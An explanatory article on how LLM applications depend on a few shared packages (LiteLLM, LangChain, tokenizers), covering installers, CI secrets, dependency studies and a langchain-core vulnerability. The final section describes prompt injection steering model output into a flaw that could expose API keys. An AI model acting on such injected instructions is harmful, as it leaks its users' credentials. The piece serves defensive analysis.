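# Software supply chain concentration in the libraries that LLM applications depend on

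## How an LLM application gets its code, and who can change it

An LLM application is a program that sends text to a large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Claude, and uses the model's output. Its developers usually write only part of the code it runs. The rest comes in packages, units of reusable code that other people publish under a name and a version number. Developers download packages from public services called registries, chiefly PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python and npm for JavaScript. The packages, the people who maintain them and the systems that build and deliver them make up the application's software supply chain.

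LLM applications tend to need the same kinds of package. A model gateway sends requests to many model providers through one interface and usually holds the keys for all of them. An orchestration framework links model calls, tools and memory into an application or agent. A tokenizer splits text into the numbered units that a language model processes. Concentration is the degree to which applications depend on the same few packages. It matters because anyone who can change such a package can change what runs in all the applications that depend on it.

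### What one install command does

The PyPI page for LiteLLM, a gateway to more than 100 models, gives Python developers a single installation command, `pip install litellm`. Python's standard installer, pip, must also install the packages LiteLLM relies on, called its dependencies, but it doesn't have the full list when it starts. As pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains, pip picks the most recent version of the requested package, reads which dependencies that version declares, picks the most recent version of each, and repeats the process for their dependencies. If two choices are incompatible, pip goes back and tries other versions until it finds a set that works together.

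LiteLLM's maintainers accept any version of tokenizers, any version of tiktoken from 0.7.0 upwards and any version of openai from 2.8.0 upwards, according to a copy of the project file for LiteLLM 1.82.6 (March 2026) on MorphLLM, a site that mirrors public code. The tokenizers and tiktoken packages split text for models, and openai is OpenAI's client library. A developer who lists only LiteLLM in an application gets all three as transitive dependencies, which are packages a program uses only because another of its packages needs them.

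The chain can be longer. DSPy, an orchestration framework, requires LiteLLM, according to the Arch User Repository, a community collection of Linux packages. A developer who installs DSPy therefore also gets LiteLLM and, through it, tokenizers, without naming either. dspy-lite's *DSPy with litellm replaced by litelm and numpy made optional*, the page for a slimmed-down variant, puts a full DSPy installation at 72 packages and the variant at 30. The variant's developer benefits from a high count for DSPy, but anyone can check it by installing DSPy.

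Installing a package can run code from it. An npm package may carry install scripts, and for years `npm install` ran them automatically, including those of every transitive dependency. GitHub, the code-hosting company that runs npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm version 12, released in July 2026, runs a dependency's scripts only if the developer has explicitly allowed them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers can review the pending scripts, approve the ones they trust and save the resulting list with the project.

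Python's installer, pip, copies a ready-built package into place without running it. But some packages come as source distributions, which pip must download and build just to learn their dependencies, according to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*. Building a package can run code its author wrote.

A package's code also runs at import, when a program loads the package to use it. In LiteLLM's example, this happens at `from litellm import completion`, the line after the install command. The example then puts the developer's OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the program's environment, a set of named values that all code in the same process can read. Any of the dozens of packages in the application can therefore read those keys, however minor its task.

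A Python package can also run code without being imported, because installing it can add a configuration file that Python reads every time it starts. According to Python's *site*, executable lines in these files run "regardless of whether a particular module is actually going to be used". Python 3.18 will ignore the older form of these lines, but version 3.15 introduced a replacement file type that also runs code at startup. Blocking install scripts therefore prevents only one of several ways a package can run code.

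### Version ranges, pins and lock files

Whether a new release reaches an application depends on how its developers specified which versions to accept. The bare name `tiktoken` accepts any version. `tiktoken>=0.7.0` accepts 0.7.0 and everything later, while `tiktoken~=0.7.0` accepts only 0.7.0 and later versions in the 0.7 series. `tiktoken==0.7.0` pins the package, so pip will install that version or none. When more than one version is allowed, pip in practice tries the highest version number first, so an attacker who can publish under the package's name needs only to give their release a higher number than the last one.

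A computer that already has a suitable version normally keeps it. Machines that install everything afresh are the most exposed, and many servers and test systems do this several times a day. After an attacker published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. That is some 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute. From these figures, PyPI's *Incident Report* estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs are unpinned. The estimate is rough because it applies a weekly average to one short window. It also counts installs rather than users, so a single busy test system counts for more than a hundred people who rarely install the library.

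Pinning the packages that an application names does not fix the versions of its transitive dependencies. A developer who pins DSPy can still get a different version of LiteLLM, which DSPy depends on, in a later installation. A lock file prevents this by fixing the exact version of every package in the installation. It also records checksums, which are short values computed from a file's contents that change if the contents change. PyPI's staff warn that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a lock file, because it records names and versions without checksums.

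The checksum matters because one release can consist of several files, for instance for different operating systems. Since January 2015, PyPI has not let anyone reuse a filename, so nobody can quietly replace a published file (Stufft, 2015, *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*). Until July 2026, however, a maintainer (or a thief with the maintainer's credentials) could add a new file to a release that was years old, and an installer might then prefer that file. PyPI now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (PyPI, 2026) reports that the staff know of no abuse of the gap. A lock file with checksums protects against such additions in any case, as long as the developer created it from clean files, but a lock file created while a malicious release was the newest one preserves that release.

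### The links upstream

The code the registry offers users depends on people and machines earlier in the supply chain. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for protecting software against tampering, divides that chain into links, and its *Supply chain threats* pairs each link with a known case. The table uses the same division.

| Link | Who can alter what users receive | Known case |
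|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Anyone whose changes the project accepts | A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, added code that redirected funds |
| Code repository | Anyone with write access, and anyone who controls the server | Attackers broke into the server of the PHP language and inserted two malicious changes |
| CI system | Anyone who can edit its instructions, and the makers of every tool it runs | Attackers planted software in SolarWinds' build system that tampered with each build |
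| Publishing credential | Whoever holds it | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file where Codecov's users download |
| Registry | Its operators, and the operators of any copy (a mirror) from which users download | A researcher ran mirrors of several registries that could have served malicious packages |

The same links apply to every dependency, so the maintainer of a small package four levels down is upstream of the application in the same sense as the maintainers of the gateway that the application's developers chose.

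Outsiders can see a malicious change in the code repository, but one made later may leave no trace they can read, because PyPI and npm do not build the packages they distribute. Maintainers build them, on their own computers or elsewhere, and upload the finished files, so the registry has no authoritative record of how a file was built. Debian, a Linux distribution, by contrast builds packages from signed source on its own machines.

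*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an outsider can reproduce a published package from its public source code. The study's software located the source code, rebuilt each package with standard commands and compared the result with the registry's copy, ignoring differences in packaging and in content that cannot run. Among packages without a signed record of their origin, it completed a rebuild for 50.9 per cent of the npm sample and 49.1 per cent of the PyPI sample. Of those rebuilds, 52.9 per cent matched on npm and 64.6 per cent on PyPI. An outsider could therefore confirm that the published copy matched its source for about 27 per cent of these npm packages and 32 per cent of these PyPI packages. The sample excluded packages with no public repository to check.

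Most of the mismatches probably have mundane causes. In the 134 cases that Solarin and colleagues traced, 61 per cent of the causes were unrecorded versions of build tools, files generated during the build, or automatic edits to the source just before packaging. One package differed because its maintainers had used version 3.2.3 of a compiler and the rebuild used 3.2.6. But these harmless mismatches make malicious ones harder to spot. In the event-stream case, also on SLSA's list, an attacker published a malicious version of a JavaScript package with no matching change in its source. Because honest packages differ from their source so often, a difference alone is only weak evidence of such an attack.

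### Why build machines hold secrets

Continuous integration (CI) systems automatically test, build and often publish a project's code. On GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, a CI run follows a workflow, a file of instructions in the repository. Many of the workflow's steps are ready-made tools from other projects, which GitHub calls actions. A machine that publishes a package must prove to the registry that it is allowed to, traditionally with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Maintainers store the token in the CI system as a secret. The same system may hold keys for cloud servers and, if the tests call real models, for model providers.

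According to GitHub's *Secure use*, anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it, which may be more people than the maintainers expect. A single compromised action can also read all of those secrets and may be able to change the repository's code. One job in a workflow can interfere with another by reading values that a later job uses or planting files that a later job will process. Even a tool that only checks spelling may therefore be able to reach the token that publishes the package. Maintainers can reduce the exposure by requiring a reviewer's approval before a job can access a secret.

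CI also has the same version problem as ordinary applications. Workflows commonly refer to an action by a tag, a label such as "v3" that the action's maintainers can move to newer code. Anyone who takes over the action can also move the tag, and every workflow that uses it then runs the new code. Naming an exact commit, the identifier of one fixed state of the code, prevents this for the action itself, but not for other tools that the action fetches. In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged these weaknesses, along with secrets that apply to whole repositories or organisations and build machines with unrestricted outbound network access. To address them, it announced lock files for workflows, narrower secrets and a firewall.

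A thief can do more with some credentials than with others. PyPI's staff describe its API tokens as "long-lived", so a thief can keep using one until somebody revokes it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that an attacker with a stolen npm token or account can upload a release directly, without going through the project's CI workflow. The malicious code then skips the project's tests and reviews. GitHub expects to block direct publishing with npm tokens that bypass two-factor login starting around January 2027. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived proof of identity from the CI workflow, which leaves no stored token to steal but makes it more important to protect the workflow.

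According to GitHub, attackers also steal secrets, often through a compromised workflow, to publish malicious packages and get into other projects. If other maintainers use a malicious package, attackers can steal their tokens and use them in the next attack.

### Vulnerabilities, poisoned releases and lookalikes

Warnings about "unsafe packages" can refer to different problems, and the right response to one can be wrong for another. A vulnerability is an unintentional flaw in legitimate code that an attacker could exploit. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 529 vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024 in 75 LLM projects. Poor control of resources such as memory, files and network connections caused 45.7 per cent of them, and failure to neutralise dangerous input or model output caused 25.1 per cent. The usual remedy is to install a newer version, although 8 per cent of the available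 fixes did not work.

A poisoned release is a malicious version published under the name of a legitimate package. Developers should update promptly to fix vulnerabilities, but those who update most promptly are also the first to receive a poisoned release. The attacker does not have to find and exploit a flaw in each application, because the application runs the malicious code itself.

A lookalike package is malicious from its first version and has a name similar to that of a popular package. SLSA's example is an imitation of Browserify, a JavaScript tool. The attacker needs no access to the real project but catches only people who mistype or misremember its name. PyPI's staff report that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, including lookalikes. Users create some 700 to 800 new projects there every day. Poisoned releases are rarer, but they reach applications whose developers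 installed the package they intended.

A vulnerability or a poisoned release reaches an application through dependencies already in place, including transitive ones its developers may never have heard of, so the number of existing users matters far more for these than for a lookalike. The developers of a single application have to trust the people and machines upstream of it. What changes when thousands of applications share the same few upstream links?

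## What dependency studies have measured

The damage a shared package can do depends first on how many applications contain it. Researchers count those applications in several ways, and their counts can differ widely for the same software.

### Direct dependents, reach and concentration

A package's direct dependents are the applications and packages whose developers list it by name. Its reach is the share of applications that depend on it directly or transitively, meaning through other packages. Suppose there are five applications. A and B depend directly on a gateway, G. C and D depend directly on a framework, F, which depends directly on G. E depends on neither. Two of the five applications, or 40 per cent, depend directly on G, but its reach is 80 per cent because C and D also depend on it through F. F's reach is 40 per cent, the same as its direct share, because no application depends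 on it through another package.

A survey asking developers which packages they chose would find two users of G, but a compromised release of G could get into four applications.

Economists measure the concentration of a market with a single index, the sum of the squares of each company's share. The same index works for dependencies if a package's share is its fraction of all pairings between an application and a package it depends on. G appears in four pairings and F in two, so their shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the index is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 0.56. If only the packages that developers list count, each share is 1/2 and the index is 0.50. The highest possible value is 1, when every pairing involves the same package.

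The index leaves out applications that use none of the packages. With 95 more applications like E, G's reach would fall from 80 to 4 per cent while the index stayed at 0.56. The index also treats packages as alternatives to each other, although an application can depend on dozens at once. If all five applications used the same ten packages, each package would have a share of 10 per cent and the index would be only 0.10. Yet a malicious release of any one of the ten could get into every application, so reach is the more useful measure for that kind of attack.

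### Which packages have the most dependents

In 2025 a group of researchers published a dependency graph of LLM-related packages on PyPI and npm. They used a language model to sort the packages into 14 groups by function, and they matched the graph against 180 known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's client library, openai, had the most direct dependents (1,891), followed by pandas, a data-analysis library (1,864), and transformers, a library for running and training models (1,043). About 2,485 packages depended on openai directly or indirectly.

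The original graph had 15,725 nodes and only 10,402 edges. Each edge can join at most two separate pieces into one, so the graph has at least 5,323 disconnected pieces, and no failure can spread from one piece to another along the recorded dependencies. Counting dependents is enough to show that a few packages have far more than the rest, but the graph does not show that a failure in one hub would spread through LLM software as a whole. Even openai's 2,485 dependents are only about 16 per cent of the packages in the original graph.

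The gaps may come from the data rather than the software. The study reports that about 85 per cent of the packages depend on one other package or none. This is hard to reconcile with the 72 packages in a full DSPy installation, unless the graph leaves out many ordinary dependencies. A later version of the study has 13,486 nodes and 28,704 edges, so the argument about separate pieces no longer applies to it. However, that version reports an average of 0.80 dependencies per package, while its own totals imply 2.13. The finding that openai, pandas and transformers are hubs is therefore more reliable than any percentage calculated from the graph.

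This graph also counts only other packages as dependents. It leaves out a company's private chatbot, however many people use it, but counts an abandoned experiment in full if its author once published it. It therefore does not measure reach as defined above.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers the repositories of 52 open-source language models. These contain a model's architecture or training code, not applications built on the model. The researchers searched the code for import statements and found 482 different packages, with an average of 39 per repository. The most used included json, os and torch, which each appeared in more than 40 of the 52 repositories.

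Of these three, only torch, the machine-learning framework PyTorch, comes from a registry. The other two are part of Python, as are about half the packages that appeared ten times or more. An attacker who steals a maintainer's PyPI token cannot publish a poisoned release of these built-in packages. Liu and colleagues include them because they can have vulnerabilities too, which is reasonable for their purpose but overstates how much the repositories share through PyPI.

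They also found that 60.1 per cent of the packages appeared in only one repository and 11 per cent in more than ten. They summarised this distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.63. The coefficient is 0 when all packages are used equally often and approaches 1 when a single package accounts for all the use. Like the concentration index, it can mislead, because it would be 0 if all 52 repositories used the same 39 packages, even though they would have every package in common.

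The concentration index for these repositories must be very low, even though torch is in more than three quarters of them. With 39 packages per repository, the 52 repositories form about 2,000 repository-package pairs. Each package can appear in at most 52 of those pairs, so its share is at most 2.6 per cent, and the sum of the squared shares is at most 0.026.

Only one of the three studies started from applications. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and programs. They read the file in which each application's developers list its Python packages, then traced the dependencies of those packages until none remained. They found 8,862 libraries, of which developers had listed 6,089 and the other 2,773 came in only as dependencies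 of other packages.

These are the data needed to calculate reach, but the paper ranks the libraries by their number of critical vulnerabilities. The image library pillow has the most, with 36, followed by the orchestration framework langchain with 24 and the machine-learning framework paddlepaddle with 20. This ranking does not show how many applications contain each library. The paper does count the applications that use each model. The most used model, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, is in 64 applications.

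Nearly two thirds of the applications in the sample had 50 likes or fewer, and the most popular category was image generation, so small demonstrations probably outnumber products that businesses depend on. The snapshot dates from July 2025, and 45.7 per cent of the applications had appeared that year. In a field growing that fast, a ranking of packages can go out of date within months.

### How long the chains are

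Ma and colleagues found that 46.61 per cent of the dependency chains had a depth of 7 and that the deepest reached 15. At such depths, the last package is several steps away from anything an application's developers chose. However, Ma and colleagues built one chain for each library, so the percentage describes libraries rather than applications, and a library used by one demonstration counts as much as one used by a thousand. They also treated different versions of the same library as separate entries, and each version can add another chain of similar depth.

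The widest application, a stock-market program, has a reported "dependency width" of 7,943, which would be 90 per cent of all the libraries in the dataset. That figure is hard to believe, and it probably counts a library again each time it appears on another path. At the other extreme, 693 applications, or 18 per cent, have a width of 1.

A long dependency chain increases the number of people who can change an application's code, though it does not in itself give a package more reach. An older study of npm, cited in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), found that installing a typical package brought in 79 packages maintained by 39 people.

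Deep chains also occur outside LLM software. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24,882 packages affected by the most widespread vulnerability in its sample. Their dependencies were most numerous four to six levels down. These packages averaged 812 dependencies, so they are far from typical, and counting packages at each level does not measure the length of a chain. The two results do not show which kind of software has deeper chains.

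### What vulnerability counts add

Liu and colleagues report that 25 of the 33 model repositories with dependency files (75.8 per cent) listed at least one vulnerable package version. Elsewhere they put the number of repositories with such files at 30, which would raise the share to 83 per cent. Their definition of "vulnerable" matters more than this discrepancy. When developers accept a range of versions, they count the entry as vulnerable if any version in the range has a known flaw. A range that starts at an old release therefore counts even if pip would install the newest release, which has the fix. This helps explain why 28.5 per cent of the ranges were counted as vulnerable, compared with 19.8 per cent of the entries that specified an exact version.

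Ma and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the Hugging Face applications depended on a library with a known vulnerability. Around 70 per cent of those had at least one vulnerable library with a corrected version available. Both studies measured whether a flawed package was present, not whether the application ever ran the flawed part of it, so the percentages overstate how many programs an attacker could exploit.

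TensorFlow (a machine-learning framework), Django (a tool for building websites) and Ansible (a tool for automating server management) account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues collected, or 71 per cent. This concentration differs from reach because each vulnerability counts once, however many repositories use the package. A package's count also depends on how thoroughly people have searched it for flaws and how they report them. TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021, and one TensorFlow release fixed 117 minor ones.

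Liu and colleagues tested whether widely used packages also had more flaws, which would make the two kinds of concentration reinforce each other. They found a rank correlation of 0.147, on a scale from -1 to 1 where 0 means no link. The p-value was 0.298, meaning that if there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30 per cent of the time.

The paper nevertheless concludes that frequently used packages are more likely to have vulnerabilities, citing an average of 31.9 vulnerabilities per package in the most used quarter and 11.6 in the least used quarter. But a single package with hundreds of vulnerabilities, such as TensorFlow, can greatly raise the average of a small group. The test doesn't rule out a link either, because it appears to cover only a small sample, the 52 or so packages with at least one reported vulnerability.

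Poisoned releases don't need an existing flaw, so a library's record of vulnerabilities matters less for this kind of attack. A small library with no recorded vulnerabilities is a better target than TensorFlow if more applications install its new releases automatically, or if it runs where keys are stored.

### Why download counts mislead

Download counts cover private applications as well as published ones, which could help with these problems. However, PyPI withdrew the counts from its official interface because of doubts about their reliability, partly due to automated downloads and caching, according to Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*.

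CI systems inflate download counts. One that starts from an empty machine 200 times a day downloads a package about 6,000 times a month. Caches and mirrors can lower the counts. If 5,000 computers in a company get their packages from an internal mirror, the registry may record a single download. Other mirrors copy the whole registry, which adds downloads for packages that nobody runs. A package with frequent releases also tends to collect more downloads than an equally popular one with few, because caches have to fetch each new version from the registry.

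Download counts also include transitive installs. When pip fetches tiktoken because LiteLLM needs it, the registry records the same download as when a developer requests tiktoken by name. Including both is right for estimating reach, but adding LiteLLM's downloads to tiktoken's to measure "LLM usage" counts many installations twice.

Tsakpinis and colleagues compared PyPI packages' download counts with their PageRank, a score based on how many packages depend on a given package, directly or through others. The rank correlation was only 0.31, so neither measure can stand in for the other. They can differ without either being wrong, since a package that companies use mainly in private applications can have many downloads and few published dependents. Download counts are most useful for following one package over a short period, as PyPI's staff did when they compared LiteLLM's downloads during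 the March 2026 attack with its normal rate.

### Is LLM software more concentrated than other software?

Any answer needs a baseline, and Tsakpinis and colleagues provide a recent one for PyPI. In February 2026 they collected 718,750 packages and about 2.07 million dependencies, then asked how much each package's upkeep matters to the rest. Their measure is a simple product:

impact = change in the package's maintenance score × number of packages that depend on it, counting itself

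The maintenance score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects activity in the project's repository over the previous 90 days. If the five applications in the earlier example were published packages, G's second factor would be 6, counting the four applications that contain it, the framework F, and G itself. The study calculated each package's impact twice, once with its maintenance score set to 10 and once with it set to 0. In both cases, 730 packages, or 0.10 per cent of the total, accounted for at least 80 per cent of the impact.

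Impact in this sense depends heavily on the number of dependents, but also on the package's current condition. A widely used package that is already in perfect health has no impact in the first calculation, and an abandoned one has none in the second. The study includes optional dependencies, which pip installs only on request, so it overstates how many packages a typical installation brings in. It also found that 311 of the 730 packages, or 43 per cent, had only one maintainer, judging by who owned the repository.

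Robinson and colleagues drew a random sample of npm packages from a list dated September 2023 and kept 1,077,946 of them. They found that 61.3 per cent had at least one dependency and that 21.6 per cent had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Counting each vulnerability once for every package it affected gave 2.15 million cases, half of them from 23 vulnerabilities. Fixing the 20 most common vulnerabilities would remove 47 per cent of the cases but would free only 16 per cent of the affected packages from known vulnerabilities, because most of those packages inherit several.

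| Software | What the authors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI, February 2026 (Tsakpinis and colleagues) | Packages, weighted by dependents and change in upkeep | 0.10 per cent of packages carry about 80 per cent of the impact |
| npm, package list of 2023 (Robinson and colleagues) | Vulnerabilities, weighted by the packages they affect | 1.5 per cent of vulnerabilities make up half of the cases |
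| 52 LLM repositories (Liu and colleagues) | Repositories that import each package | 11 per cent of packages appear in more than ten repositories |
| The same 52 repositories | Vulnerabilities reported in each package, unweighted | Three packages have 71 per cent of the vulnerabilities |

These results can't be ranked against one another because each row reports a different measure. Population size also distorts the percentages. A whole registry includes many packages that no other package uses, which lowers the hubs' share of the total. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, counted only packages that the developers of at least one model had chosen to import.

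Liu and colleagues make one direct comparison, with a 2023 study by Alfadel and colleagues of 698 Python packages with known vulnerabilities, and conclude that vulnerabilities are more concentrated among the packages that LLM repositories use than in Python generally. They give a Gini coefficient of 0.81 for the LLM packages but no matching figure for Python generally, and TensorFlow strongly affects the result. Even if the conclusion is right, it describes where people have found vulnerabilities, not how many applications share a package.

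LLM packages appear, if anything, to have fewer dependencies than other packages. PyPI as a whole averages 2.9 dependencies per package in the data of Tsakpinis and colleagues, while the graph of LLM packages averages 0.7 in its original version and 2.1 in the later one. The doubts about missing edges make this weak evidence.

Concentration was well established before LLM applications became common. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites earlier work by Zimmermann and colleagues showing that npm's dependencies concentrate risk in a small set of maintainers. LLM applications inherit that pattern because they use the same registries and many of the same general-purpose packages, such as pandas and pillow.

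More recent evidence suggests that some LLM-specific packages are also very widely shared. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) covers programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. Of these programs, 81.1 per cent used one of the protocol's official development kits, and the developers of the other 18.9 per cent wrote the equivalent code themselves. This figure is closer to a measure of reach than most of those above because it is a share of applications. But there are separate official kits for different programming languages, so the reach of any one kit is probably lower. The sample also contains only programs that use MCP, so it cannot be used to estimate how many LLM applications use the protocol.

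There is good evidence that LLM software's dependencies are concentrated, but none that settles whether they are more concentrated than those of other software. A fair test would use the dependency files of many LLM applications to work out every transitive dependency and calculate the reach of each package, then do the same for other Python applications of similar age and size. Ma and colleagues already have the data for the LLM applications, but nobody has completed the comparison.

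## Gateways, orchestration frameworks and tokenizers

Without a full comparison of the packages' reach, the best evidence about concentration is what each package does, who publishes it and what its code can read while it runs.

### Gateways

Each model provider has its own client library, login method and formats for requests and errors. A gateway hides these differences from the application. According to *litellm 1.110.4* (2026), the registry page from LiteLLM's maintainer, BerriAI, developers can import the package as a library, which runs inside their own program and uses the keys in that program's environment. They can also run it as a proxy, a separate server through which all of an organisation's applications reach their models.

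An application sends the proxy a request in OpenAI's format, along with a virtual key that works only at the proxy. The proxy checks which models the key allows and how much its owner has spent. It then chooses a provider, rewrites the request in that provider's format and attaches the real provider key. When the answer comes back, the proxy converts it to OpenAI's format and records the cost.

Developers converge on a few gateways because somebody has to keep the code for each provider up to date. LiteLLM's wide coverage attracts users, some of whom contribute code for more providers. Its repository had 375 contributors by April 2025, according to *litellm-proxy-extras*, a page on Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source packages. BerriAI names Netflix, Stripe and two toolkits for building agents, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, among LiteLLM's adopters.

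LiteLLM had 564,712 monthly downloads in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *litellm*. By November 2026 it had 97.0 million, according to the *litellm* page on pepy.tech, a site that tracks PyPI downloads. The two services may count differently, but that would not explain a 170-fold increase. Ecosyste.ms also found 116 packages that depended on LiteLLM in 2024, and there are probably many more now. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* lists five projects that changed their dependency files to exclude the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026: DSPy, the agent framework CrewAI, the coding agent OpenHands, and MLflow and Arize Phoenix, which help developers track and monitor models.

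Far fewer people can publish LiteLLM than can contribute to it. In May 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed seven maintainers for the 23 packages it associates with the repository. It also listed 42 security advisories, which are a good reason for users to update often. BerriAI published more than 50 versions in the first 25 days of November 2026, about a third of them test versions. At that pace, users are unlikely to notice a release that the maintainers did not intend.

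None of these versions accounted for more than 4.1 per cent of downloads in the quarter to mid-November 2026. Version 1.82.6, the last before the malicious releases of March, still had 7.4 million downloads in that quarter, presumably because many developers pinned it during the incident and never upgraded. Pinning protects them from new malicious releases but also blocks eight months of security fixes.

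### One database for every provider's key

According to LiteLLM's security documentation, the proxy stores the provider keys that operators enter in a PostgreSQL database, in one table for model settings and another for credentials, and encrypts them all with a single key. That encryption key is the SHA-256 hash of a secret the operator chooses, called the salt key, or of the master key if the operator has not set one. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* says the master key is also the administrator's key, which can create all the others. Without a separate salt key, anyone who has the master key and a copy of the database can therefore both run the gateway and decrypt its credentials.

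The encryption protects the provider keys if someone steals a copy of the database. It does little against malicious code in the proxy, or in any package the proxy loads, because the proxy must decrypt the keys to send requests. Operators can keep credentials in an outside service such as AWS Secrets Manager, but the proxy still has to fetch them. The same database also stores unencrypted logs of requests and answers unless the operator turns logging off, so a thief may also get whatever users typed.

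After a theft, the operator must cancel and replace the keys at every provider. Changing the salt key would not help, and LiteLLM warns operators never to change it because that would make the stored credentials unreadable.

Centralising the keys still has a security benefit. Without a gateway, a company with 40 applications and five providers may have 200 copies of provider keys in 40 places. With a gateway, each application holds only a virtual key with its own spending limit, and the five real keys are stored in one place. A leak from one application then does much less damage, but a compromise of the gateway can expose all five provider keys. Rival gateways involve the same tradeoff. Portkey's *Virtual Keys* says that Portkey encrypts its customers' provider keys and stores them in its own vaults, so one supplier holds the keys of many companies.

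How hard LiteLLM is to replace depends on how developers use it. An application that sends requests to the proxy may contain no LiteLLM code. BerriAI's example uses OpenAI's client library with a different server address, so developers could change that address to switch to another gateway that accepts the same format. Moving the organisation's virtual keys, spending limits and records takes longer.

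A program that imports LiteLLM only for basic calls can switch to a smaller library. The PyPI page *litelm* describes one with two direct dependencies, compared with 22 for LiteLLM. It has no proxy server, router, response cache or cost tracking, and its developer says it is not a replacement for LiteLLM if users need those features. One of its two dependencies is openai, so a program that switches drops LiteLLM but still depends on another widely shared package.

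### Orchestration frameworks

An orchestration framework manages an application's repeated calls to a model and to tools. Suppose a user asks an accounting assistant which invoices are overdue. The framework sends the model the question, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools. If the model's output contains a request for a database search, the framework runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a final answer.

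The company LangChain publishes the best-known family of these frameworks. Its langchain package provides ready-made agents that run on LangGraph, a lower-level framework. LangGraph can save an agent's state, resume its work later and pause for a person's approval (LangChain, 2026). The langchain package also requires langchain-core, which defines the interfaces shared across the family. If a model provider implements those interfaces, its models can be used throughout the family (LangChain, 2026). Each new integration makes the family more useful and adds another package that depends on langchain-core.

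Spectra Assure, a service that scans packages for security problems, counted about 1,460 dependents of langchain-core in September 2025 (*langchain-core v0.3.73*). In November 2026, pepy.tech recorded a 30-day total of 158.0 million downloads for the package (*langchain-core*). LangChain describes its core components as having the largest install base in the LLM ecosystem. Tokenizers have higher download counts, so those counts do not support the claim if the ecosystem includes tokenizers.

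PyPI's *LangChain* page lists 120 projects under one LangChain account. An attacker who took over that account could publish malicious versions of many packages, whereas a stolen token limited to one project would expose only that project. Every installation of langchain-core also includes langsmith, the client library for LangChain's monitoring service, so users depend on the same publisher for several packages.

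DSPy brings the LiteLLM gateway with it, but not every framework includes a gateway. For example, langchain 1.2.15, from April 2026, directly requires only langchain-core, langgraph and the data-checking library pydantic. Version 1.4.0 of langchain-core, from May 2026, directly requires nine packages, none of them a gateway or tokenizer. Later versions may require more. Arch Linux's *python-langchain-core 1.7.5-1* (2026) lists 28 dependencies, although a Linux distribution's list can include packages needed only for building and testing.

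LangChain developers can add LiteLLM through a separate package, langchain-litellm. Similar add-ons exist for Pydantic AI, another agent framework, and LlamaIndex, which developers use mainly to connect models to documents. PyPI Stats' *pydantic-ai-litellm* lists about 21,300 downloads in 30 days for the Pydantic AI add-on, and Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* recorded 329 a month for the LlamaIndex add-on in 2024. If these figures are typical, a framework adds much to LiteLLM's reach only when it requires LiteLLM as a dependency.

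The process that runs the framework usually holds the model provider keys and the credentials for every tool the agent can use. In the invoice example, these include the password to the accounting database. An attacker who steals a provider key can run up bills and perhaps read data stored at the provider, but one who compromises the framework may also get into the company's own systems.

Frameworks are also the hardest of the three kinds to replace, because much of an application, including its tools, messages and saved state, follows the framework's formats. A team that leaves LangGraph has to rewrite the code that uses those formats and may have to convert the saved state of agents that are halfway through a task.

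### How one mistake in langchain-core spread

In December 2025 LangChain fixed a critical vulnerability in langchain-core (CVE-2025-68664). The flaw came from a check the developers had left out, not from tampering with the package.

Programs built on LangChain often save messages and other objects as text and load them later, for example to keep a chat history or reuse an earlier answer. LangChain marks its own objects in the saved text so it can rebuild them. According to GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, the saving code did not distinguish these objects from outside data with the same mark. When a program loaded the text, LangChain could treat an attacker's data as one of its own objects.

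Some of the data came from the model's responses, so the attacker did not need access to the application's servers. An attacker can influence those responses through prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. By default, a loaded object could also read environment variables, where many applications keep their API keys.

The flaw was in every version before 0.3.81 and in versions 1.0.0 to 1.2.4. Cyata (2025), the security firm whose researcher found it, reports that it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. Earlier researchers had studied LangChain's tools and integrations closely but had found very little in the core library those components share. The researcher who found the flaw received $4,000, compared with the project's previous maximum of $125 on the same reporting platform.

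Cyata illustrates the scale with about 98 million downloads of langchain in a month. Far fewer applications were at risk, because the flaw exposed only those that used the software in one of the 12 vulnerable ways listed in the advisory. One of these was an older method of streaming events, and its newer version was safe. Neither Cyata nor the advisory describes a real attack that used the flaw.

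The maintainers acknowledged the report on 5 December, a day after receiving it. They released version 1.2.5 on 22 December and version 0.3.81, for users of the older series, a day later. They also stopped loaded objects from reading environment variables by default and restricted which objects a program could load, although they knew this would break some existing applications.

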